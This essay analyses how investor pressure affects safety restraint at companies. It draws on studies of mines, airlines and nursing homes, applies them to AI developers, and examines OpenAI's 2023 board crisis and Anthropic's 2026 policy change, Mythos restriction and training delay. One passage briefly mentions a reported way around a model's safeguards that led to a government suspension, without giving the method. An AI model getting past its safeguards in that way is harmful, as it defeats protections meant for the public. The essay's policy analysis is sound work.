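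A board that wants rapid growth may grant its chief executive more stock options and also approve more new products, which probably lead to more recalls regardless of how the chief executive is paid. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of safety, because a company that looks hard for defects will find more to recall.

The link was weaker for chief executives who had been in the job longer. *Throwing caution to the wind* (Gilroy, 2015) reports almost no link for founders. Wowak suggests that founders care more about protecting their companies than about a large payout. That is mildly encouraging for founder-run AI companies, but a founder who protects the company from a recall may not protect the public from a risk the company expects to survive.

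### Pollution

People who breathe a factory's emissions may have no dealings with its owner, whereas employees can quit and customers can buy something else. UCLA Anderson Review describes a 2022 study that applied Caskey and Ozel's approach to pollution. It found that American companies released 15% more toxic material when they were close to an earnings forecast than when they were far above or below it. This comparison has the same weakness as the one for injuries, because busier factories also pollute more.

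Sophie Shive and Margaret Forster (2020) compared greenhouse gas emissions at listed and private companies. They found that independent private companies polluted less than similar listed ones, while companies backed by private equity firms did not differ from listed ones. Among listed companies, emissions were lower where mutual funds held more of the shares, so greater ownership by professional investors does not necessarily mean more pollution. Because the study compares different companies, it cannot show that a given company would become cleaner if its ownership changed.

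Pat Akey and Ian Appel found that toxic emissions fell at the plants of companies that activist hedge funds had targeted, mainly because the plants produced less. The plants did not do much more to control pollution. Activists often want a company to shrink or close unprofitable operations, and the benefit to neighbors is a side effect. An activist who thought an AI developer was spending too much on training might also reduce risk unintentionally, but one who wanted faster releases would not.

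### Who pays and who can see

Comparisons within a single industry explain these results better than comparisons between, for example, mines and nursing homes. Caskey and Ozel found that companies under pressure had lower injury rates where injuries cost them more. Among companies that barely met their forecasts, injury rates were 4.8% lower in states with high premiums for workers' injury insurance, and more than 6% lower where unions were strong. Injury rates were also lower at companies that relied on government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk.

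Inspection also matters. Gilje and Wittry found that when the government closed or moved inspectors' offices, leaving inspectors much farther away, violations and productivity both rose at mines owned by listed companies, but not at privately owned ones. They also cite research on a law requiring listed companies to include mine safety records in their financial reports. After the law, safety improved and miners produced less per hour, even though inspectors had already been collecting the records.

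Attention from the market can help in the same way. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* links lower injury rates to coverage by more analysts, especially at companies with weak governance. Managers were also more likely to discuss safety on investor calls when more analysts were present. Analysts can both help and harm safety at the same company, because their questions about accidents give managers a reason to prevent them, while their profit forecasts give managers a reason to save money this quarter.

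Investor pressure seems to do the most damage when the harm is hard to see and falls mostly on others. It can improve safety when accidents and waste have the same cause, such as managers who do not know what is happening on the factory floor. An owner who fixes that problem to increase profit will also prevent injuries. The evidence on people entirely outside the company is thinner than the evidence on employees and patients, and it would be stronger if more of it came from sudden changes in ownership or pressure.

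### From mines and airlines to AI

An AI developer's ordinary failures, such as a model deleting a customer's files, fit this explanation fairly well. Investors who supervise the company closely may well make such failures less common, much as the new owners in the buyout study seem to have reduced injuries. A small chance of catastrophe is more like the violations that increased in the coal mines. Each shortcut saves money immediately and probably does no harm, and a manager can take many shortcuts before anything goes wrong.

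The size of the effect is much harder to carry over to AI firms. In the earlier example, a company ran a one-in-a-thousand risk of causing $10 trillion of damage, so the expected harm was $10 billion. The table shows what the expected harm would be if closer investor control or greater pressure changed the risk by the same proportion as in some of these studies.

| Result applied to AI | Change in risk | Change in expected harm |
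|---|---|---|
| Injuries after buyouts (Cohn and colleagues) | 11.1 to 15.0% lower | $1.1 billion to $1.5 billion less |
| Injuries near a profit forecast (Caskey and Ozel) | 5 to 15% higher | $0.5 billion to $1.5 billion more |
| Deaths in private equity nursing homes (Gupta and colleagues) | 11% higher | $1.1 billion more |
| Deaths in mines under listed companies (Gilje and Wittry) | 440% higher | $44 billion more |

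The coal mines are probably the best match, but their number is one of the least certain. It would be a mistake to pick $44 billion or to average the four rows. The direction of the effect is more believable than any of the amounts, though it too could be wrong if investors came to see catastrophic risk as a threat to the company itself.

AI also lacks some of the protections in these industries. Airlines, mines and nursing homes all had government inspectors and safety standards, which limited how much managers could cut precautions. Rose thought tighter inspection might explain why profits had no clear effect on safety at large airlines. Where legal standards for AI are weaker, managers have more room to cut precautions under pressure, so the effect of investor pressure on safety could be larger than in the studies. Stronger standards would reduce that effect regardless of what investors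 wanted.

AI executives may also differ from the managers in these studies. Few of the studies had data on what managers believed about safety, but most of the managers presumably did not fear that their product would end the world. An AI executive who does fear this may resist investor pressure that would have worked on a mine manager. If so, her company has more restraint to lose when investors overcome her resistance or replace her. Where executives mainly want to build the most powerful model, the studies provide little evidence about what investors would change.

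Some of the pressures in the studies apply less to companies that their founders control. Shareholders cannot easily dismiss the founders of Anthropic or Meta for missing a forecast. But a missed forecast can still lower the value of employees' shares and make it more expensive to raise money, which the companies need to pay for computing power. The findings on debt and cash are therefore more relevant to these companies than the findings on managers who fear for their jobs.

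Rose had data on about 980 accidents and still could not settle whether profits affected safety at large airlines. Researchers will never have that many AI catastrophes to study, so they would have to count the shortcuts firms take before those shortcuts cause an accident, as the mine inspectors do.

Researchers could record how long each company tests a model before release, how many safety findings are unresolved at launch, and how often executives overrule the safety team. If testing got shorter near the end of a quarter or just after a rival's launch, that would be evidence of pressure. Outsiders would need access to the companies' internal records to check, since a company that chose its own figures could report only the flattering ones. They would also need a way to judge the quality of the tests, because a company could meet a 30-day testing target by running easy tests.

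## Two tests: OpenAI in 2023 and Anthropic in 2026

Most managers in the industry studies worked for investors or lenders who could replace them or cut off their funding. Investors could not vote out the leaders of OpenAI in 2023 or Anthropic in 2026. OpenAI's directors used that freedom to dismiss the chief executive, but had to take him back within five days. Anthropic's leaders dropped a promise to pause, restricted one model and delayed training another. Investors did not visibly resist, but they may not have minded.

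### Five days at OpenAI

In 2023 a nonprofit's board controlled OpenAI's business. The board's duty was to the nonprofit's mission, and OpenAI advised investors in writing to think of their money as something like a donation. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board. The six directors were Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

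On Friday, November 17, the other four directors dismissed Altman on a video call and removed Brockman as chair. They announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and gave no examples. Microsoft learned of the dismissal minutes before the public did. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive, and Brockman resigned that evening.

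On Saturday, investors and senior staff pressed the board to bring Altman back. Employees had a particular reason to worry, because the dismissal put a sale of their shares in doubt. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead the purchase at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value early that year. The directors also talked to Anthropic about a merger that would have put Dario Amodei in charge of both companies, but the companies did not merge.

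Talks about Altman's return failed on Sunday. The board hired Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch, to replace Murati. A few hours later Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at the company.

By the end of Monday, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. The signers wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs, and Microsoft's chief technology officer later said publicly that the company would match their pay. Murati signed, and so did Sutskever, who said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

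Late on Tuesday, November 21, the two sides agreed that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined him. Microsoft soon got a nonvoting observer at board meetings, and the employees' share sale went ahead in early 2024.

### How far safety was the motive

Several people in a position to know denied that the dispute was about safety. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, told staff that weekend that nothing related to the company's finances, business, safety or security had prompted the board's decision. Shear, who had asked the directors for their reasons before he took the job, wrote that they had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. According to a summary OpenAI released in March 2024, a review by the law firm WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust,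 not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The new board commissioned that review and never published it in full.

Toner said on a podcast in May 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. In *The Optimist* (2025), the journalist Keach Hagey describes a meeting at which Altman said an internal safety board had approved three additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the safety board had approved only one. Hagey also reports that Altman told Murati the legal department had exempted a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, from the safety board's review. When Murati checked, the company's top lawyer said he did not know where Altman had got that idea.

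Sutskever testified in October 2025 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in 2026. He said he had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. He had wanted to see Altman dismissed since at least a year earlier, but had waited until most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman. Much of the memo relied on material from Murati, which Sutskever had not checked with the other people involved. In hindsight, he thought the board had rushed, partly because it was inexperienced.

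These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The directors thought they could not trust what Altman told them, including about safety, and they apparently did not object to a particular model. A board that cannot trust its chief executive cannot judge whether a release is too risky. Safety was probably one reason the directors cared so much about candor. But the dismissal did not delay a model or pay for any tests, so it was at most an attempt to keep the power to do so later.

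### Why the board gave way

The directors had little to lose financially, and nobody could sue them for failing to maximize profit. Employees and Microsoft had much more money at stake.

An employee who hoped to sell $2 million of shares would lose most of that money if the company fell apart. If she signed the letter, either the board would give in and the sale could go ahead, or it would hold firm and she could take a similar salary at Microsoft. Signing therefore carried little risk for her, and the risk fell as more colleagues signed.

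Employees may also have signed the letter for reasons other than money. Many admired Altman, and the board had given them no evidence against him. Some probably signed because everyone around them had. It's impossible to tell from the letter alone which motives employees had, but the share sale could matter even if nobody was greedy, because it gave almost everyone at the company a reason to want the crisis over quickly.

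Microsoft had no vote either, but it supplied OpenAI's computing power and held a license to much of its technology. Its job offer made the employees' threat to leave believable. A board can resist shareholders who ask for a new chief executive, but it has little left to control if nine-tenths of the staff leave for a company already licensed to use the technology.

Sutskever testified that when executives warned of OpenAI's destruction, Toner replied that destroying it could be consistent with the mission. This is a defensible reading of a mission to benefit humanity, but destroying OpenAI would not have stopped the work. Most of the researchers would have gone on building similar models at Microsoft, an ordinary company whose directors answer to shareholders, so even OpenAI directors who cared only about catastrophic risk had a reason to give in.

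The attempt may have left OpenAI with less restraint than before. Two of the directors who had questioned Altman's account of safety were gone, and he had shown that his staff would leave with him. In May 2024 Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had together led a team on the long-term safety of AI, left the company. Leike complained publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power. The team might have struggled even without the crisis, since OpenAI was growing quickly and product teams wanted the same chips.

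In an essay for *The Economist* that month, Toner and McCauley concluded that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives. Their experience supports this, though the board might have lasted longer if it had prepared its case, explained itself to staff and warned Microsoft.

### Anthropic drops a promise to pause

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, two months before the OpenAI crisis. Anthropic wrote that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models became dangerous faster than it could build safeguards. It also reserved the right to change its commitments if other developers did not match them. On February 24, 2026, it removed the pause commitment. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a commentator's essay from June 2026, lists the replacements: regular risk reports, outside review in some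 cases, and safety goals that the company calls nonbinding.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense while competitors were racing ahead. Time also reported that the new policy made a narrower promise to delay development if Anthropic's leaders thought both that the company was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. According to the essay, the research group GovAI largely accepted the company's reasoning but warned that other developers had copied Anthropic's policy and might now copy the retreat.

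The essay blames investors' expectations. Anthropic raised $30 billion that month at a valuation of $380 billion, and the essay points out that each time the company loosened its policy, its valuation was higher than before. This is weak evidence, because Anthropic's valuation rose so steadily that almost any policy change would have coincided with a higher one. A better argument is that a company will find a promise to stop hard to keep if it needs fast growth to justify its valuation. Kaplan's explanation supports the same conclusion, since investors would be less impatient if no rival could overtake the company.

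Outside investors probably could not have forced or prevented the change. Under earlier versions of the policy, the board approved revisions after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose appointees became a majority of the board only in April. Anthropic's managers therefore gave up the commitment while they were largely free of shareholder control. They also gained slack, because a binding rule limits executives who want to release a model as well as investors who want it released.

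Dropping the promise did Anthropic little harm that outsiders can measure. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that SaferAI, a group that grades developers' risk management, had already cut the company's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in 2024 and to 1.7 in 2025, with no apparent effect on its funding. In late May 2026, three months after Anthropic dropped the promise, investors valued it at $965 billion.

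### Selling Mythos to a few

In April 2026 Anthropic gave only invited organizations access to Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It wanted defenders to be able to fix their systems before attackers had similar tools. By June about 200 vetted organizations in more than fifteen countries could use the model. On June 9 the company released Claude Fable 5, its first generally available model of that class, with filters that sent risky biology and cybersecurity requests to an older, weaker model.

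About nine weeks after the restriction began, ordinary customers could buy something comparable. Anthropic expected about $10.9 billion in revenue for the second quarter. If a full release would have added 10% to that, the nine-week delay cost roughly $750 million. The true cost could be much smaller, because large models are expensive to run and the company may not have had enough chips to serve everyone.

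Anthropic probably recovered some of that money. The invited organizations got an early look at a powerful model, and other customers learned that Anthropic's best model was capable enough to be dangerous. A widely used model that helped criminals attack banks would also have harmed the company. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues that the market rewards visible restraint, such as a restricted release, but cannot reward restraint in training decisions. Long-term investors might well have chosen to restrict Mythos themselves.

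Investors could not have voted to stop the restriction, but one large investor may have helped stop the release that followed. On June 12 the US Commerce Department issued an order that led Anthropic to suspend both models worldwide. According to the essay, the order came after Amazon's chief executive took a report of a way around Fable's safeguards to the White House. Amazon is a major customer and shareholder of Anthropic, so its interests did not simply favor the fastest possible release.

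### The listing and the November delay

In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must slow how fast they improve their models so that safety work could keep up. Karpf (2026) replied in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A company in the lead has less to lose from a slowdown that binds everyone, and rivals who accept one may give up their best chance to catch up. Amodei could still be sincere, but the proposal was not obviously bad for Anthropic's shareholders.

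Anthropic listed on November 19, in what *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) calls the largest initial public offering on record, at $81 billion. The filing had disclosed to investors what they were buying, and *Anthropic IPO tests AI safety promises as profits loom* (Ortutay, 2026) cites experts who thought it gave the company wide leeway to judge for itself whether it was benefiting society.

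Eleven days later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced three kinds of restraint:

- Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January.
- It would hold back the general release of new frontier models. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the aim was to let safety and security measures keep up with development.
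- For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it would not use the model for research on making later models more capable.

The company had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Models already on sale were unaffected (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

Amodei said that no incident had prompted the training delay. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. He described six weeks as very substantial when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But he rejected stopping AI development altogether, unless Anthropic came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

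This goes further than Mowshowitz expected from the October filing, which he had read as a refusal to slow down unilaterally. It also comes close to the "governed pause" proposed in *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, which would apply to the next model, take effect before release, and follow a rule the company had accepted in advance. Anthropic's delay meets the first two conditions. On the third, Amodei said the company had only recently decided to require a higher standard, so it adopted the rule at about the same time as the delay.

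A commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, asked whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one model and planned to spend the next six weeks refining it anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a false claim this public. Transferring more than 100 staff is also expensive and hard to fake. Still, nobody outside the company can compare the announced schedule with the one it would otherwise have followed.

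### What the delay cost

If the next model would have raised revenue by 10%, as in the earlier example of a 90-day delay, selling it six weeks later would cost Anthropic around $800 million, which it can easily afford. A co-founder with 1.3% of the shares would bear about $10 million of the loss. The cost would be much larger if a rival used the time to take customers permanently, and smaller if Anthropic used the idle chips productively.

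Outside shareholders had no vote that could have stopped any of this. The board could have overruled Amodei, and senior researchers could have made the staff transfers difficult by quitting, but there is no public sign that either group tried. Unlike OpenAI's directors, Amodei had the support, or at least the acceptance, of the people who would carry out his decision.

Some of the delay would probably pay for itself. Better security directly benefits shareholders, because a thief who copied a new model's weights would get for almost nothing what Anthropic had spent a fortune to train. Amodei also wrote that many recruits chose Anthropic for its responsible practices, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. If restraint attracts scarce researchers, investors benefit from that too. He also claimed that the company had often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead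 for its mission, but he did not say how much.

The staff transfers and the 14-day wait are harder to explain as good business. Moving engineers from capabilities to safety slows future products, and few customers will know how long Anthropic waited before using a model in its own research. But the announcement had a political use. Amodei presented these steps as a demonstration of laws he wanted for the whole industry, which would also slow Anthropic's rivals.

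Public disapproval may also have contributed to the delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months. On the day of the listing, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters, and a former employee who had resigned over safety spoke to them. According to Elhauge's theory, criticism influences an executive most when it comes from people he knows and respects. The protest probably came too late to cause the delay, because the company had already disclosed a similar delay.

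### How investors reacted

Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when trading opened after the announcement. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that they were up about 8% to $98.85 in early trading. The rise added well over $100 billion to the company's value and more than $1.5 billion to each co-founder's stake, at least on paper. If the delay caused the whole rise, it gained many times what it cost and did not require any managerial slack.

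There are good reasons to doubt that. Anthropic's October filing had already mentioned a delay in training a new model, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that the final prospectus also disclosed the delay and gave protection against stolen weights as the reason. The company has not said that this was the delay Amodei announced, but the purpose and timing match. If it was, attentive investors knew about most of it before they bought their first shares.

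The shares were also volatile. They opened 34% above the $83 offer price on November 19 and were down 6% before trading began the next morning (Reuters, *Anthropic’s post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade*, 2026). On November 24 they dropped 9% and fell below $83 (Moadel, *Anthropic Tumbles 9%, Trades Below IPO Price Despite Canaccord's $135 Target*, 2026). By the time Amodei published his essay, they had regained at least $8. An 8% rise was not unusual for this company. Rumors that it had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption had also circulated over the weekend.

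Investors may even have taken the delay as a sign that the next model would be very powerful. The safest conclusion is that shareholders did not punish Anthropic for announcing six weeks of restraint, though they might have reacted differently to six months.

### How much time it buys

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how far the announcement would postpone dangerous AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives a median of two to three days for the six-week training delay, about 5 to 7% of its length, and thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic's researchers will keep working while the training run waits, so most of the progress that leads to later models will continue.

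The waiting period matters more if Anthropic keeps it up. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's forecasting model to estimate when superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability, would arrive.

| Measure | Estimated postponement | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
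| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks for fully automated AI research, and 4 weeks for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 37 days for superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | 126 days for superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait, as Amodei proposes for the law | About 2 months for fully automated AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |

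These estimates are uncertain, and because they come from one model, their rough agreement does not independently confirm them. Gould and Bostock explain that a wait gains limited time because researchers can continue with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days inadequate and compares it to slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h near a cliff in fog. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, is more hopeful and thinks even a short wait would help prevent a loop in which models improve their successors without human review.

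If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, it could lower the risk from the next model without postponing anything, a benefit that a count of days postponed would miss. But research continues, existing models stay on sale and no rival has to wait, which limits the delay's effect as well as making it affordable. A delay that gained several months would probably cost investors far more.

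### Why two cases settle little

OpenAI also paused training in 2026. Reece notes that Altman and Brockman mentioned the pause in a post published the same day as Amodei's essay. The two companies have different owners and different mission guardians, so Anthropic's structure cannot fully explain its restraint. Both companies may have been responding to the same alarming events, or to the same fear of regulation.

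The two episodes also differ in too many ways for us to tell which difference mattered. OpenAI's directors dismissed a popular leader without explaining why. Amodei founded his company, chose many of its senior staff and asked them for six weeks. He might have faced a revolt like OpenAI's if he had tried to stop training for two years, and OpenAI's old board might have survived if it had only asked for a month of extra tests.

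Outsiders also see only some of the decisions. They know about the delay Anthropic announced, but not about any that its safety staff requested and its executives refused. A company gains from publicizing its restraint and has little reason to disclose that it refused a delay.

None of these episodes shows what managers do when a long delay would clearly cost investors a lot of money and staff also object to it. Anthropic may face a closer case in January. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying he could extend the delay if safety and security have not improved enough by then. An extension would be harder to explain as part of a normal training cycle, and investors would not have known about it when they bought their shares.

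## What closer alignment with investors would remove

If Anthropic extends its training delay in January, shareholders who object will not be able to vote to stop it. Investors could gain more influence over AI companies in several ways, from paying executives in shares to lobbying for a new legal duty. Most of these would end some waste or recklessness, but also some restraint that protects the public.

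### A higher price for delay

In the earlier rule, a manager delays a model when avoiding guilt and blame (s) is worth more to her than the delay costs her:

s > aC + pL

A $1 billion delay cost the manager $6 million: $1 million from bearing 0.1% of the loss, and $5 million from a 5-percentage-point increase in her risk of losing a job worth $100 million to her. Closer alignment might raise her share of the loss to 2% and the added risk to 30 percentage points. The delay would then cost her $20 million plus $30 million, so the threshold for delaying would rise from $6 million to $50 million.

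Four managers, each considering a $1 billion delay, would respond as follows:

| Value to her of avoiding guilt and blame | External harm the delay would avoid | Choice at a $6 million threshold | Choice at a $50 million threshold | Effect of the change on society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 million | $10 billion | Releases | Releases | None |
| $8 million | $50 million | Delays | Releases | $950 million gain |
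| $30 million | $10 billion | Delays | Releases | $9 billion loss |
| $80 million | $10 billion | Delays | Delays | None |

Moderately worried managers yield to investors first. Society gains when the second manager stops giving in to a noisy campaign, but loses far more when the third releases a dangerous model. Investors put the same pressure on both, because neither a manager's share of the loss nor her risk of dismissal depends on how much harm the delay avoids.

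The fourth manager still delays, but with a 30% risk of dismissal each time, she has a 34% chance of keeping her job through three delays, compared with 86% when the risk was 5%. Her successor will probably worry less. Until she is replaced, the remaining restraint comes from people with very strong convictions, some of whom may be badly wrong about the danger.

Closer alignment with investors is likely to end long delays before it ends safety research, because less expensive restraint should last longer. A $20 million research program costs a manager with a 2% share only $400,000, and few managers lose their jobs over a program of that size.

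### Shares and earnings targets

When a board pays its chief executive in shares, she bears more of any loss. Raising her share to 2% would, by itself, lift the threshold to $25 million. It would also make waste more expensive for her, so a needless $100 million headquarters would cost her $2 million instead of $100,000. She would have a similar reason to avoid an oversized training run.

A company controlled by its founders can still give them shares that they cannot sell for years. An Anthropic co-founder would already lose about $13 million if the company lost $1 billion. If the board gave her shares that she could not sell for ten years, she would have more reason to prevent accidents that might hurt the company later, but no more reason to prevent harm that the company never pays for.

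Earnings targets can remove even restraint that investors would accept. Suppose a chief executive will receive $10 million if quarterly revenue reaches $17 billion, and the company is on course for $17.1 billion. Her safety team asks for two more weeks of testing, which would push $200 million of sales into the next quarter. If customers wait, investors lose almost nothing, but she loses her bonus. A similar cause may explain the higher injury rates that Caskey and Ozel found at companies that barely met their forecasts.

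Targets also make it harder for a manager to let projects drift. A founder who controls the company can miss a target without losing her job, but her staff's bonuses may depend on meeting it.

### Two tasks, one of them measured

Tying pay closely to profit can weaken safety even when nobody intends it to. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) use schoolteachers to explain the problem. Critics of paying teachers by their students' test scores warn that teachers will teach what the tests cover and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. In 1989 a South Carolina school caught a teacher who had gone further and given her students the answers.

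An AI executive's two tasks could be profit and safety. In the simplest version of the model, she puts effort t₁ into profit and t₂ into safety. The owners can measure profit, perhaps with some error, but they cannot measure safety. They pay her

pay = w + b × measured profit

where w is a fixed salary and b is the bonus rate. An hour of either task tires her equally, so only her total effort, t₁ + t₂, affects her comfort.

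If b is above zero, she can raise her pay without working longer by moving an hour from safety to profit, so she moves every hour. If b is zero, she gains nothing by favoring profit. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do some work without a bonus, so she still works, and she divides her time however the owners ask. They show that if the company is worth nothing without the unmeasured task, its owners do best to pay a fixed salary, even if they can measure the other task perfectly.

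The result is less extreme if the executive has a conscience, which the original model leaves out. Suppose she values the peace of mind from her first hour of safety work each week at $2,000, and from each further hour at $100 less than the one before. If an hour spent on profit earns her a $500 bonus, she will spend about 15 hours a week on safety. If it earns her $1,500, she will spend about five. She is just as conscientious as before, but she now gives up a larger bonus for each hour she spends on safety.

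Working on profit may also make safety work easier if the tools her engineers build to find dangerous behavior also make products more reliable. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that when tasks help each other in this way, owners should reward the measured task more strongly. This may hold for ordinary reliability, but a long delay takes time away from selling the product.

The model assumes that owners value both tasks. Investors who would lose money in an accident have a reason to weaken the profit bonus. They have no financial reason to weaken it to protect people outside the company, so even investors who understood the model might protect only the kinds of safety that benefit them.

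A fast-food franchisee pays the chain at most 10% of sales and owns the restaurant's long-term value, so she has strong reasons both to sell burgers today and to keep customers coming back. Managers of chain-owned restaurants typically get no explicit bonus for sales or profit, which might tempt them to neglect the future. An AI founder with a large stake is more like the franchisee, since she has reasons to protect both this year's revenue and the company's future. But her stake does not make her compensate the public for harm.

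### A seat on the board

A venture fund may ask for a board seat in return for its money. The director it appoints can vote on budgets, help dismiss the chief executive and see documents that most shareholders cannot. If the seat raised the manager's added risk of dismissal from 5 to 30 percentage points and left her share of the loss at 0.1%, the threshold would be $31 million.

Restraint that executives hide is especially vulnerable to a director appointed by an investor. An executive can tell the public that a launch is late for technical reasons, but a director can ask what the tests found. The same questions can expose an incompetent manager who uses safety as an excuse. If the tests show that the model would lose customers, the director might also support a delay.

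Investors usually cannot force their way onto the board of a company with a controlling holder. When Anthropic listed, its investors lost the one seat they had been able to fill. Even at private companies, investors may have to accept weak terms if many want to invest. *When Everyone Wants In* (2026), the law firm Goodwin's account of AI financing terms, gives the example of a veto that investors can use against a sale of the company only if it would return less than an agreed multiple of the money invested.

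### Money that arrives in stages

Investors can also influence a company by withholding its next round of funding. Weiss (2026), in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, explains that venture investors usually invest in rounds, so their power grows as a startup runs out of cash. The startup can look for money elsewhere, but new investors may become suspicious if the existing ones, who know the company best, refuse to continue.

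Weiss shows how this pressure can defeat a guardian who controls the company and cares only about society. The company is almost out of money and depends on one investor. A safety feature would make the product somewhat less profitable but add 10 units to its value to society. The investor threatens to let the company close unless it releases the product immediately, without the feature. If the company closes, society gets nothing.

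| Value to society without the feature | Value with it | Guardian's choice without the threat | Guardian's choice under the threat | Loss to society from the threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | −5 | No release | No release | 0 |
| −5 | 5 | Release with the feature | Let the company close | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | Release with the feature | Release without the feature | 10 |

In the last case, the guardian gives in because a less safe product is still better for society than no product. Only someone who put minimizing risk above everything else would hold out, and she would also reject products that did more good than harm. So a guardian who compromises with investors may be sincere but in a weak bargaining position.

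The investor's position may be weaker than the example implies. If he lets the company close, he loses his own investment. He probably wouldn't accept that loss over a feature that only slightly reduces profit, so a guardian who understands this could refuse to give in. His threat is more believable if he has already written off the investment, or if he wants to show other founders that he carries out his threats.

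Staged funding can also prevent recklessness. An investor who thinks a founder is wasting money on ever larger models can refuse to pay for the next one, even if the founder controls every vote. This would save investors' money and might slow a dangerous project. In the current market, though, the founder may easily find another investor.

Suppliers of computing power can apply similar pressure. Weiss notes that large technology companies often provide a startup with both money and chips, and may care more about early access to its technology or selling cloud services than about its profits. For instance, Zinner reports that AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic stock as Anthropic received and deployed AMD's chips. Under such terms, pausing data center construction delays the investment, though a few more weeks of testing may not delay it.

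Anthropic's share sale reduced this kind of pressure. Google and AMD bought $12.5 billion of stock, which counted toward funding they had previously promised on conditions, so Anthropic now has that cash without having to meet the conditions. It still has to pay for computing. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Broadcom supplies equipment, offers financing to help Anthropic pay its rent, and recently bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock.

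The founders' votes do not reduce these bills. Long release delays are the restraint most at risk, because a company may need revenue from new models to meet payments years away. The same payments leave managers less money for pet projects. But signing the contracts may itself have been overexpansion, in which case managers have to sell more models to cover the cost.

### Activists and takeover bids

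Activist hedge funds often buy shares in a company only after deciding what they want to change there. Strine (2017), then Delaware's chief justice, complains in *Who Bleeds When the Wolves Bite?* that the fund managers who vote on such plans seem to think in terms of gains over one to two years. On that timescale, a safety program that might prevent an accident in five years looks like an easy cost to cut. An unnecessary data center might too, and Altimeter's letter to Meta showed that an investor can push for slower spending on AI.

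Strine adds that the people whose savings are at stake have little say. On average, Americans get 64% of their income from wages, so a campaign that raises share prices by cutting jobs can leave many of them worse off. A similar conflict could arise over AI. Someone with $50,000 in a fund that has put 2% of its money into one developer gains $100 if a rushed launch lifts the developer's shares by 10%. She might not accept even a tiny added chance of catastrophe for $100, but the fund manager votes the shares.

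A takeover bid threatens hidden restraint more directly. Suppose a developer with no controlling shareholder is worth $100 billion on the stock market. Its managers refuse to sell their strongest models and say that caution will eventually win more customers. A buyer who plans to sell those models offers $140 billion. Shareholders could previously only guess what the caution was costing them, but the bid offers them $40 billion above the company's market value to give it up.

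Elhauge says that the takeover bids of the 1980s "monetized the mushy." A bid well above the market price made it much harder for managers to claim that unprofitable conduct would eventually pay off. Shareholders could sell to a buyer who would end that conduct, and managers who feared a bid could end it themselves to raise the share price.

Shareholders may sell in a takeover even if most of them prefer restraint, for the reasons Hart and Zingales give. Elhauge thinks this justifies letting managers defend against takeovers, although he acknowledges that some managers supported such defenses just to protect their jobs. Without such defenses, the threat of takeover could work almost like a legal duty to maximize profit.

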